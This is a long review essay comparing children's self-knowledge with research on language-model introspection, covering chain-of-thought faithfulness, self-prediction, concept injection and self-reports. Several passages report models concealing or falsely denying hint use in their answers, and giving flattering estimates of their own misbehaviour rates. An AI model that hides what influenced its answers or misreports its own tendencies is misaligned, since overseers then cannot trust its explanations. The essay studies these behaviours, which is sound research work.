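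Another result is more consistent with omission than with embarrassment. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If embarrassment were the cause, we would expect the model to hide harmful hints more often, since those are the ones that led it astray. But a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the model's reasoning, which gives it something to discuss, while a helpful hint may agree with that reasoning. The model may also mention some harmful hints only to reject them, which would not be an admission that they influenced it.

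Young's strongest evidence for concealment is that models acknowledge hints more often in the chain of thought they write before answering than in the final answer they give the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the influence of hints and suppress it in their replies. The difference suggests that they often have the information, which counts against confabulation. But a final answer is normally a short summary, and people also leave out much of their working when they give one. The keywords may also show only that a model noticed a hint, not that it understood the hint's effect.

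Omission can't explain every case. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models used a hint to answer a question while writing that they saw no hints in it. These false denials could be confabulation, if the hint affected the answer without the model detecting it, or concealment, if the model had learned to deny using hints.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought may be faithful even if it leaves something out. Ericsson and Simon took a similar view of people who think aloud, and quoted the psychologist Duncker's remark that a record of their thoughts is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". By this standard, the model's comments about Saturn might be a true record of part of its reasoning. But a reader would think those comments were enough to make it choose Saturn, and without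 the professor they weren't. Models also don't seem to leave out hints just to save space, since Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

Researchers could try to separate concealment from confabulation by asking about Saturn again and telling the model that it may rely on the professor. If the model had been hiding the professor's influence because it had learned that such reliance was wrong, it should now be more likely to mention that influence. If it couldn't detect the influence, permission should make little difference, and it would probably go on explaining how fast Saturn spins. They could then ask the model directly whether the professor had affected its answer, as Nisbett and Wilson's interviewers asked shoppers about position, and see whether a different model could guess the truth equally well.

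## Self-knowledge or a general theory of how minds behave

An experimenter shows a three-year-old a crayon box and asks what is in it. The child says "crayons", and the experimenter opens the box to reveal birthday candles. She closes it and asks what the child thought was inside before she opened it. Many three-year-olds say "candles". They often give the same answer when she asks what a friend who has never seen the box will think is inside.

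A small child's mistake about her own earlier belief is more surprising than a mistake about a friend's, because she stated that belief aloud only a minute before. The mistake also affects how she understands her own behaviour. In an experiment in Atance and O'Neill's *Acting and Planning on the Basis of a False Belief*, children who had said that a box held crayons fetched paper to draw on before they saw that it held candles. Those who couldn't recall what they had thought also couldn't explain why they had fetched the paper.

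Nisbett and Wilson compared adults with observers to see whether people know more about their own reasons than an outsider could guess. The crayon box raises the same question about beliefs, and psychologists and philosophers have answered it very differently.

### One theory for everybody, or a monitor for oneself

Gopnik (1993), in *How we know our minds*, argues that people have no special access to their own beliefs. A child gradually learns a theory of how minds work and applies it to herself as well as to others. Until about the age of four, her theory does not allow for false beliefs, so she assumes that everyone, including her earlier self, believes what is true. Adults feel that they see their own thoughts directly only because they are so practised at inferring them, just as a chess master can seem to see at a glance that a position is lost.

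If Gopnik is right, mistakes about oneself and about others should appear and disappear together. She and Meltzoff argued that they do. In their account, children understand pretending and simple seeing before the age of three, desires between three and four, and false beliefs and the sources of beliefs after about four, both in themselves and in other people. Children can even be wrong about their own recent hunger. Gopnik and Slaughter asked hungry children whether they were hungry, let them eat as much as they wanted, and then asked whether they had been hungry before the snack. On tasks like this, 30–40% of three-year-olds said they had felt the same way all along.

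Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, propose a separate monitoring mechanism instead. To report a belief such as "it is raining", the mechanism copies the belief, inserts the copy into the frame "I believe that ___", and stores the result as a new belief. It reports desires and intentions in much the same way. Nichols and Stich think this mechanism is innate and works well before a child has a full theory of how minds behave.

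But the monitor can only detect a state. To work out what caused the state or what it will lead to, people have to use the same theory they apply to others. Nichols and Stich therefore expect adults to be wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings, and three-year-olds about how they know what is in a drawer, even if both can say what they currently want or believe.

Nichols and Stich's main objection to Gopnik's view is that someone can sit still and say what she is thinking, even though she is doing nothing she could interpret. If her theory of minds draws on the thoughts themselves, she doesn't need the theory to report them. Gopnik once suggested that people vaguely sense their own mental activity as a "Cartesian buzz". Nichols and Stich can't see how someone could learn from a buzz that she wants to spend Christmas in Paris.

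Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, accepts that people can introspect what they see and what they picture in their minds, but argues that they cannot introspect what they believe or decide. On his view, they work out their beliefs and decisions by interpreting themselves, so quickly and unconsciously that the knowledge feels direct. Even a person sitting still has something to interpret, such as her mental images. She would know herself better than an observer does when this extra evidence is informative, and would credit herself with beliefs she does not have when it is misleading.

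### "I don't know" comes before "you don't know"

Very young children seem to know some things about themselves before they know them about other people. In *Growing out of your own mind*, Sobel (2023) cites a 2017 study by Harris, Yang and Cui. In that study, two- and three-year-olds said "I don't know" more readily than they pointed out that someone else didn't know. They also asked whether other people knew something more often than whether they themselves did. Children of this age typically fail the crayon-box test.

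An experiment by Wimmer and colleagues had a similar result. Three-year-olds either looked into a box or didn't, and were quite good at saying whether they knew what was in it. They did significantly worse on an almost identical question about another child they had watched look or not look.

Nichols and Stich count Wimmer's result as evidence against a single theory for self and others, and an early monitor would also explain what Harris and colleagues found. But a supporter of Gopnik or Carruthers could reply that the question about oneself is easier. A child can realise that she is ignorant just by noticing that no answer comes to mind, but to realise that her friend is ignorant, she has to understand that people who haven't looked don't know.

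Rohwer and colleagues' hidden-toy experiments favour this reply. Three-year-olds admitted that they didn't know what was hidden when they had seen no toys beforehand, but usually claimed to know when they had seen two. A mechanism that detected knowledge should have registered their ignorance in both cases, unless the children who saw two toys actually believed that a particular one was inside.

The crayon box seems to be a problem for the monitor, since a three-year-old with a working monitor should have recorded her belief that the box held crayons. Nichols and Stich answer that she did record it, but that her memory of it is weak, so when the experimenter asks about the past, her immature theory that people believe what is true overrides the memory.

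They admit that this would look like a convenient excuse without independent evidence, and they cite an experiment by German and Leslie. Each child hid a biscuit, someone moved it while the child was behind a screen, and the child then searched in the wrong place. Some children then watched a video of their own search, while others watched a different child in the same situation. Those who saw themselves were much more likely to say that the searcher had been wrong about where the biscuit was. If children relied only on one theory for everybody, watching themselves shouldn't have helped more than watching another child. But seeing themselves might have reminded them of hiding the biscuit, and they could have worked out their earlier belief from that, as Carruthers would expect. The experiment therefore shows that memory matters, but it shows less clearly where the memory came from.

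Both sides also have to explain how performance changes with age. In 2001, Wellman and colleagues reviewed more than 50 studies and found no significant difference between children's answers about their own past beliefs and their answers about other people's false beliefs. Sobel repeated the analysis with 91 papers and datasets, then looked separately at those in which the same children answered both questions. He also analysed the answers of 1,231 children aged three to five from his own laboratory. In all three analyses, young three-year-olds did better on the question about themselves, and older four-year-olds did better on the question about someone else.

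The effect is small. Sobel estimates that a study with 200 children in each age group would detect the reversal less than half the time, which may be why earlier researchers missed it. In his own laboratory, the experimenter always asked about the other person first, but the pattern also appears in studies that used the opposite order.

Gopnik's theory predicts no difference between the questions, and a monitor alone doesn't explain why the advantage should reverse. Following Harris, Sobel suggests that people have special access only to beliefs they still hold. Once a child understands that she was wrong about the crayons, she has to reconstruct what she used to think, and knowing about the candles makes that harder. She has no old belief to reconstruct when she thinks about her friend.

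Carruthers argues that evidence from childhood can't settle the dispute. Robbins (2009) replies in *Guilt by dissociation* that it is premature to conclude that knowing one's own mind and understanding other people's never occur separately. The small, shifting differences in Sobel's data don't clearly support either of them.

### Predicting the second letter of an answer

Researchers can run a more controlled version of this comparison on language models, because they can give a model and an outsider the same information. A model that has only a general theory of how AI assistants behave should predict its own behavior no better than the outsider does, while a model with something like a monitor should do better. If models interpret themselves as Carruthers thinks people do, any advantage should depend on evidence the outsider lacks.

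Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of the answers they would give to questions. Suppose the question is which country comes next after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and a model would answer "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers show the model the same question and ask what the second character of its response would be. The correct prediction is "o". The model has to reply without writing out any reasoning.

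Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then tested it on new kinds of question. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This improvement could come from learning facts about GPT-4o that any model could learn, so Binder and colleagues also trained a different model, Llama 70B, on the same facts. It predicted GPT-4o correctly only 36.6% of the time. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. More training data didn't close the gap. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

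In another experiment, the researchers changed the behaviour of the trained GPT-4o by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its answers had changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old answers.

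Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself, working out internally that it would say "Togo" and then reading off the second letter. Similarly, a person might check whether she still remembers a poem by starting to recite it silently. Such a prediction would be grounded, but the model needn't understand why it answers as it does.

Self-simulation would also have limits. The trained models couldn't predict what they would name the main character of a story, which depends on many words they had yet to produce. They also couldn't predict whether their answers would lean towards an opinion in the question.

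### A comparison with near-twins

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their design and training data, so a model that resembles one of them may predict it more easily. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore compared models with others very similar to them. Some of their 21 open models were versions of OLMo 2 trained from different random starting points. The others ranged from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

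They measured each model's knowledge of grammar by comparing the probabilities it gave to two nearly identical sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and by asking it which was the better English sentence. If a model uses its own knowledge when it answers, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model.

Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model, though the match was somewhat closer between similar models than between very different ones. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The result was the same when they looked only at the largest models, and when they asked which of two words better continued a text, even if the text was a random sequence of words, where knowing good English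 would help little.

The models understood the questions. When asked directly about grammar, models with at least 70 billion parameters gave more accurate answers than judgments based on the probabilities they assigned to sentences, while for smaller models the probabilities were more accurate. Larger models' answers also agreed more closely with the sentence probabilities of large models in general, but each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of other large models.

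This result contradicts Binder's less directly than it seems to, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and Binder's untrained models also did poorly. To find out whether Binder's result depends on how closely the predicting model resembles the model it predicts, researchers could train a near-twin of Llama to predict Llama's answers. If the twin did about as well as Llama, Llama would have no privileged access, but its predictions could still be grounded, since each model could be predicting Llama's answers by running its own computation.

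Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that without any such training, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In their benchmark's four tasks, a model predicts a particular word of its own answer, predicts what it will choose in a moral dilemma after reasoning about it, identifies which version of a question produced one of its answers, and writes clues from which a fresh copy of itself must guess a secret word. Models that did well on one task didn't reliably do well on another, which is evidence against a single monitor that serves all four.

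The most striking result comes from the dilemmas, where GPT-5.2's forecast of the choice it would make after reasoning was much closer to that choice than its immediate answer was. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has access to its later decisions. But when they asked a different model, Qwen3-32B, for a forecast, its attention spread more widely over the text of the dilemma, which they think led to a more careful analysis. GPT-5.2 may also have analyzed the dilemma more carefully when asked for a forecast, without using any knowledge of itself. They could check by asking another model to forecast GPT-5.2's choices with the same instructions. Their comparison between models also lacks pairs of very similar models, so models may have predicted themselves better on average partly because each resembles itself more than it resembles the others.

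### How often would you give in?

People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether it would lie, or abandon a correct answer if a user objected, than to ask for the second letter of its next answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict such tendencies. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, giving in to pushback, ability in different subjects, cheating on tasks, misusing tools, lying under pressure, breaking rules while acting as an agent, and more serious misbehaviour by agents. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, and count twelve in all because they ran the frontier models both with and without reasoning.

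In the pushback test, for example, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often Llama 3.3 70B abandoned a correct answer in each of many exam subjects, then asked it to predict those rates. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often. Llama predicted 0% for every subject, which scores zero. When Blandfort and Pawar showed it the exact questions they had used, its score reached 0.20. The average behaviour of other models predicted Llama's rates better, scoring 0.37 without using any of Llama's own predictions.

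The table gives the average correlations across models and evaluations.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on the model, given the same record | 0.28 |
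| The model on itself, given the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions (average) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | 0.53 |

Models made better predictions when they had more information, but not when they were asked about themselves. Given the exact questions, their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" were at least as good as their predictions about themselves (0.28 against 0.24, a difference that could be chance). Other models' averaged answers reached 0.35, but this exaggerates how little a model knows about itself, because an average of many guesses usually beats a single guess. A fairer comparison is whether one model's answers about itself fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. They correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour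 and at 0.25 with that of other models.

This comparison also counts against the idea that models answer questions about AI in general by generalising from their own case. If they did, their answers about themselves and about AI in general should both fit their own behaviour clearly better than anyone else's.

Models might fail such a test because they all behave alike, which would leave nothing personal to know. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour is peculiar to it:

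share peculiar to the model = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation any predictor could reach given the measurement noise. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. It was only about 0.04 for ability in different subjects, since models tend to do badly in the same subjects. For rule-breaking by agents it was as high as 0.97, yet models still predicted their own behaviour poorly. However, they were given only the opening of each task, and it is hard for any predictor to forecast a long interaction from its first few lines.

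Models may still know a little about themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, self-predictions based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour. But a model could achieve this without knowing anything about itself if it understood the questions better than the average of other models' behaviour reflects.

Another result suggests that some of these tendencies are hard to predict by any method. Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios resembling those in each evaluation and recorded what the model did in them. Its behaviour there predicted its behaviour in the real evaluation with a score of only 0.14. A low score for the model's self-report may therefore partly reflect how much its behaviour depends on the details of a scenario.

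The one clear effect of the word "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, models estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points below when they had the exact questions. When asked how many exam questions they would get right, they rated themselves higher than AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs confirming. The bias also differs from the crayon-box error because the models favored only themselves, whereas a three-year-old who says she always thought there were candles in the box credits her friend with the same correct belief.

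Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of the smaller models. They scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. This comparison used only four of the nine evaluations, because some frontier models behaved so consistently in the agent tasks that there was almost no variation to predict. Where frontier models or reasoning did improve models' predictions about themselves, predictions about AI in general improved too.

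Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on records of its own behaviour. Improvements on one type of prediction didn't carry over broadly to others, and the training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. For example, suppose a model gives in to 30% of objections about law, and researchers train it to say so. If the training also makes it more stubborn, it may now give in to only 10%, and the answer it learned is out of date.

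### One answer or a habit

Binder and colleagues and Blandfort and Pawar can both be right because they tested different kinds of self-prediction. To predict the second letter of "Togo", a model can run the computation that would produce "Togo" and report on the result. It can't answer "How often do you give in when someone objects to your answers about law?" in the same way, because it would have to simulate many conversations and count. Blandfort and Pawar similarly say that a property of one answer exists in the pass through the network that produces it, but no single pass contains a rate across many situations. Their training results also fit this explanation, since practice at predicting single answers didn't improve the models' predictions of general tendencies.

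People face the same difficulty, but they can remember what they did. Someone who has often backed down in arguments may know it without simulating anything. A model normally keeps no memory of its earlier conversations, but this may not explain its ignorance. When Blandfort and Pawar supplied a record of those conversations, an outside model used it better than the model itself did, and models did no better with their own records than with another model's. For general tendencies, then, Gopnik's theory may describe these models better than it describes children, because they apply one theory to themselves and to others, with a flattering bias when the question is about themselves.

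The distinction between one answer and a habit doesn't explain every result. Choosing the next word is about as close to a single output as a task can be, and Song and colleagues still found no advantage there. Training in self-prediction and the choice of comparison model more likely explain that disagreement.

The Qwen3 model that learned a character's random preferences for washing machines is a harder case. It reported how much it cared about noise and price, which are general tendencies, and it could not have worked out the numbers from a theory of AI assistants. But a dislike of noise affects every choice between two machines, so it may be present in each pass through the network, whereas the rate at which a model gives in only summarizes the outcomes of many separate conversations. Models may be able to report the preferences that drive their choices but still be poor at predicting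 how often they will behave in a given way.

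## Noticing and denying one's own internal states

Young children are bad at saying whether they are thinking about anything right now, and language models often deny having an internal state when researchers know one is present. Reporting a current state looks far easier than predicting how often you will give in to objections, which requires summing up many occasions.

### Waiting, with nothing in mind

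Flavell (1999), in *Cognitive Development*, reviews experiments that he, Green and other colleagues ran on what children know about thinking. Older children and adults assume that something is going through a person's mind when she sits quietly, waiting, but preschoolers often don't. They don't even take it for granted that a person's mind is "doing something" while she reads, listens or talks to somebody.

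Preschoolers know that thinking happens inside the head, that only people and perhaps some animals do it, and that someone can think about things that are absent or don't exist. But they seem not to realize that people are thinking almost all the time.

Preschoolers make the same mistakes about themselves. If an experimenter asks a five-year-old to think silently about which room at home has her toothbrush in it, and then asks what she was just thinking about, she may well say "nothing" or name something else. Flavell reports that preschoolers are very poor at recalling both that they were thinking and what they were thinking about, even in tasks designed to make this extremely easy. They also seem largely unaware of their own silent speech, and may not know that speech can be silent. He notes one exception, a study by Estes of mental rotation, which means imagining an object being turned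 around.

Young children sometimes underestimate minds, but they also credit sleeping people with too much awareness. In one study, 61% of five-year-olds said that people who are deeply asleep and not dreaming know that they are asleep. The figure fell to 39% at seven, 28% at eight and 11% among adults.

At around seven or eight, children also become more reliable at reporting their own recent thoughts and better at understanding how thoughts affect feelings. *Development of Children's Understanding of Connections Between Thinking and Feeling* describes two studies that asked why a person's mood had suddenly changed for no visible reason. Eight-year-olds and adults suggested that the person had thought of something, but five-year-olds seldom did. The five-year-olds also tended not to realise that people might cheer themselves up just by thinking of something happy.

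A child might deny having had a thought because she doesn't know that minds are always active and so has no reason to look for one. Or she might know this but not attend to the thought before it is gone. The first explanation fits Gopnik's single-theory view, since children make matching errors about themselves and others. It fits Estes's exception less well, unless children learn about some mental activities sooner than others.

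If models developed the same way, they would at first fail to notice their internal states and deny having them, and would later learn to notice and name them. This is easier to test in a model than in a child, because a researcher can put the "thought" into the model directly. An experimenter can't be sure that the five-year-old thought about her toothbrush.

### Adding a concept to a model's activity

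Lindsey did this to Claude models with concept injection, the technique he used in his planted-word experiments. The first step is to find the model's internal pattern for a concept such as bread. At each layer, a model's activity is a long list of numbers. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded these numbers just before it replied, and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words. The remainder, *v*, is roughly the part of the activity specific to bread.

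He then starts a new conversation, explains that he can inject thoughts into the model's network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, he changes the model's activity *h* at one layer:

*h* becomes *h* + *αv*

Here *α* is the strength of the injection. The word "bread" appears nowhere in the conversation. On control trials, Lindsey asks the same question but injects nothing.

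A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injection before mentioning the concept, and names the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer from its own words that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well. The public Claude models never falsely claimed an injection in 100 control trials. When Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

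The model usually failed to notice weak injections, while strong ones dominated its response. With a strong "dust" pattern, it reported a speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes it denied the injection while showing its effects, a little like a child who insists she isn't thinking about anything and then asks where her toothbrush is. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model said it detected no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

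To test whether an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer is no. Yes answers did not increase. He also tested whether the model was claiming to detect injections just so that it could talk about the injected concept. When told to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections. But the model needed to be told what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes more often after an injection (42%) than without one (20%), but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

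The two most capable models did best in these tests, but they are closely related, and capability made little difference among the rest. Some unreleased variants, which differ from the public models only in post-training, claimed injections that had never happened, while others did better than their public versions. None of the base models tested could tell injection trials from control trials.

### When the ability appears in training

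In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the point in training at which this changes. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought on about 40% of injection trials and 42% of control trials, in which nothing was injected. So the base model typically erred by reporting thoughts that weren't there, the opposite of preschoolers, who typically deny thoughts they do have.

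The researchers could test a checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of training. The base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning both made many false claims. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, in which the model is trained on pairs of replies to the same request to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse.

Macar and colleagues then repeated parts of the training with variations, starting from the fine-tuned checkpoint unless the table lists another starting point. The score is the percentage of injections the model detects minus the percentage of control trials in which it falsely reports one, so a model that can't tell injection trials from control trials scores about zero.

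| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Released checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Released checkpoint after preference training | +9.8 |
| Preference training, repeated by the researchers | +14.4 |
| The same, with better and worse replies shuffled | +0.6 |
| The same, with better and worse replies swapped | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the better replies alone | −13.5 |
| Preference training applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |

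The comparison between replies matters more than their content. Leaving out any one subject area from the training data made little difference. None of this training was about injected thoughts. The ability to detect and name them is modest, since the released preference-trained checkpoint did both correctly on only 3.5% of injection trials.

The researchers traced detection in Gemma to two groups of internal features, which form a circuit that the base model lacks. Features in later layers push the model towards answering "No" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to injected patterns and switch the later ones off. Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on mostly the same later ones.

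When Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and pushed the model's activity from one towards the other and then back, both directions triggered detection in 23% of pairs. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that some concepts happen to lie along a single "yes" direction in the model's activity, because pushing the opposite way should then never produce a yes.

The default "No" makes the model miss many injections, but it also makes a "Yes" informative, which it wasn't in the base model. Macar and colleagues add that the refusal behaviour models learn in post-training hides part of their ability to detect injections.

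### Something unusual, probably an apple

A model could notice that its activity had changed without knowing what the change was about. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (March 2026), Lederman and Mahowald argue that this is what usually happens. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Counting only intelligible replies, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32% at the best layer for each. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

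Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 75% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, though at only 21%. Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected. If Qwen could partly detect the injected concept, its wrong guesses would probably be related to it, such as "flour" or "butter" for "bread". Its guesses look more like the answers a person gives when asked to name anything at all.

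The correct answers seem to come from the injection's direct effect on what the model says. An injected pattern for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread, whether or not it has detected the pattern. To test whether this explains the correct names, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection when Qwen began to reply. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also came later in a reply than wrong ones. The wrong guess "apple" typically appeared after about 12 words, while the right word took between 15 and 43, depending on the layer. The model apparently starts with a default guess, and the injected pattern sometimes shifts it to the right concept before the model names one.

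This agrees with Macar and colleagues, who found that detecting and naming depend on largely separate mechanisms. It also means that some of the correct names in Lindsey's 20% might be a side effect of the injection. In those cases, the detection would still be grounded, but the name would be much less impressive. Lederman and Mahowald compare their finding with Nisbett and Wilson's account of adults, who may register that something has influenced them and then invent what it was.

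Children's reports can be vague in a similar way. When preschoolers say that someone is thinking, they are often surprisingly poor at saying what about, even with clear evidence. But Flavell's preschoolers also often miss that they were thinking at all, which these models sometimes get right. The three-year-olds who felt an object in a tunnel had the opposite problem to the models, since they knew what the object was but couldn't say how they knew. A useful study would check whether a child who misreports her own thought also tends to name one of a few familiar things.

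Some of Qwen's detections are doubtful as well. Under a strong injection, it agreed 29% of the time that it could feel that it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought in itself more often than this at the same layer and strength, so a tendency to agree with strange suggestions doesn't fully explain its detections. But because of that tendency, a control that uses ordinary questions, such as Lindsey's, may be too easy to pass.

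### An odd prompt or an odd state?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model may be able to tell that something is odd but not that the oddity is inside it. They added a third kind of trial to Lindsey's experiment, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, without altering its internal activity.

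When the only possible answers were "injection" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected real injections and made few false claims on ordinary control trials. Singh and colleagues remark that Llama would be substantially more introspective than the Claude models by that standard. But Llama and Gemma also reported an injection when the researchers had only changed the prompt. Neither could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart when the options were a changed prompt, changed activity and no change. Llama did about as well as chance and chose "changed activity" too often, while Gemma mostly said that nothing had changed.

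The mistake is understandable in the version with two answers, because telling a model that it is obsessed with bread does change its internal activity, and "injection" was the only answer that could report this. The mistake is more serious in the version with three answers, because the model only had to check the prompt, which contained the instruction to be obsessed. Opus 4.1 might do better, since it could often name an injected word and still copy out the sentence it was reading. But outside researchers can't run the test on it, because they can't alter its internal activity.

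Singh and colleagues found a different shortcut in experiments that resemble biofeedback. Researchers measure a model's activity while it reads a sentence and label the sentence "high" or "low" based on the measurement. After seeing some labelled examples, the model has to label new sentences. If the measurement separates kind acts from cruel ones, the model can label them correctly without the view of its own activity that the task seems to require. It can judge, for example, whether a parent in the sentence was kind to her baby. When Singh and colleagues derived the labels from a measurement with no such meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to that of always giving the most common label. With another type of label, a simple classifier that saw only the input did about as well as the models.

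Their last argument would apply even to a model that passed all these tests. Everything a language model does depends on its internal activity, but nobody calls it introspection when a model decides whether a film review is positive. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a second process that is about the first and can fail separately from it, as when someone gives the right answer with the wrong confidence. They accept that the circuit in Gemma is a step towards such evidence, but it might be a general detector of anomalies. Researchers could test this by giving Gemma the "obsessed" prompts. If the same early features respond, the circuit isn't specific to changes made inside the model.

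Another reply is to ask the model where the change happened. Suppose researchers add the pattern for bread while the model reads the fourth of five sentences, then ask during which sentence they added it. A tendency to say yes would not help the model answer, and a guess would be right only one time in five. But the model might pick the fourth sentence just because it seems odd, as if someone had inserted the word "bread". A better test would also put the actual word "bread" out of place in the second sentence. If the model still picked the fourth, it would be distinguishing a word in the text from a change to its own internal state.

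### Whose state is it?

Even that result would not satisfy Zakharova, who argues that introspection needs a subject who persists through time, and that current models lack the necessary psychological continuity. This requirement concerns what kind of thing can introspect, so no result from a single conversation could show that a model meets it.

Another objection is easier to test. If you feel a toothache, you can be wrong about its cause but not about whose toothache it is. Zakharova argues that models' self-reports lack this protection against error, because they rest on public text that would support the same judgement about another system. Concept injection seems to answer this objection. The text before the reply is the same on injection and control trials, so it can't explain the difference in the answers.

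But one of Lederman and Mahowald's controls unexpectedly supports the objection. They injected a concept into a model and asked it whether a *different* model had received an injection. For many layers, the model answered yes as often as it did when asked about itself. For some layers it answered yes more often about itself, and the researchers rely on those layers in their later experiments. The signal may therefore be real without being marked as the model's own.

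Zakharova also objects that a definition based on self-monitoring would cover the self-regulation found throughout complex systems. The human body keeps its temperature steady, and nobody thinks it introspects to do so. Gemma's circuit differs in that it affects an answer to a question about the model itself. How much this difference matters depends on whether the answer changes when the question is about someone else.

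### States that nobody injected

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested eight models' reports of their own states across 100 conversations of ten turns each. The models had 1 to 27 billion parameters. To measure a state such as happiness, they recorded the model's activity while it played a happy character and a sad one, and used the difference as a scale. They did the same for interest, focus and impulsiveness. After each turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9.

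The models' ratings had little to do with their states before the question. Over a conversation, their ratings of their own happiness, interest and focus rose while the internal measures of these states fell. Even where a rating and the earlier state were positively related, the earlier state explained on average only 2% of the variation in the rating, while the state just after the question explained about 14%. Asking the question changed the state, but asking about the length of the last reply changed it just as much.

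Pushing a model's activity towards "happy" usually raised its rating of its own happiness, so the ratings carried some information about its internal state. But the rating of one state was often more closely tied to the measure of another state than to the measure of that state, and the ratings changed little when the researchers asked about the user instead of the model. So these models, too, reported something real but didn't identify it well or distinguish it from someone else's state. Larger models did no better, though even the largest is small by current standards.

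A question may also disturb a child's thoughts. By the time she understands "What were you just thinking about?", she is thinking about the question, but she can still remember thinking about the toothbrush if she noticed the thought at the time. Martorell and Bianchi asked the models about their present states, so a low score may partly reflect truthful answers about states that the question had changed.

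### Two reasons for saying no

In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) measured how often 115 models deny having preferences or experiences. In each of 4,595 conversations, the model first said which writing task it would choose for its own enjoyment, then did the task, and then answered a survey about what it had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11% of the conversations and gave denials in the survey in 18%. The rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences 5% of the time but gave denials in the survey 85% of the time. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family mostly gave denials at both points, while 84 of the 115 models rarely did so at either.

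DeTure argues that developers train models to deny such things, and that this teaches them to misreport themselves. Differences this large between models are hard to explain without post-training. But the study compares finished models, so it can't show which part of their training produced the denials. It also doesn't show that the denials are false. A model that picks a writing task when told to may have a preference, meaning a stable tendency, but nobody has an independent way to measure whether it experienced anything while writing.

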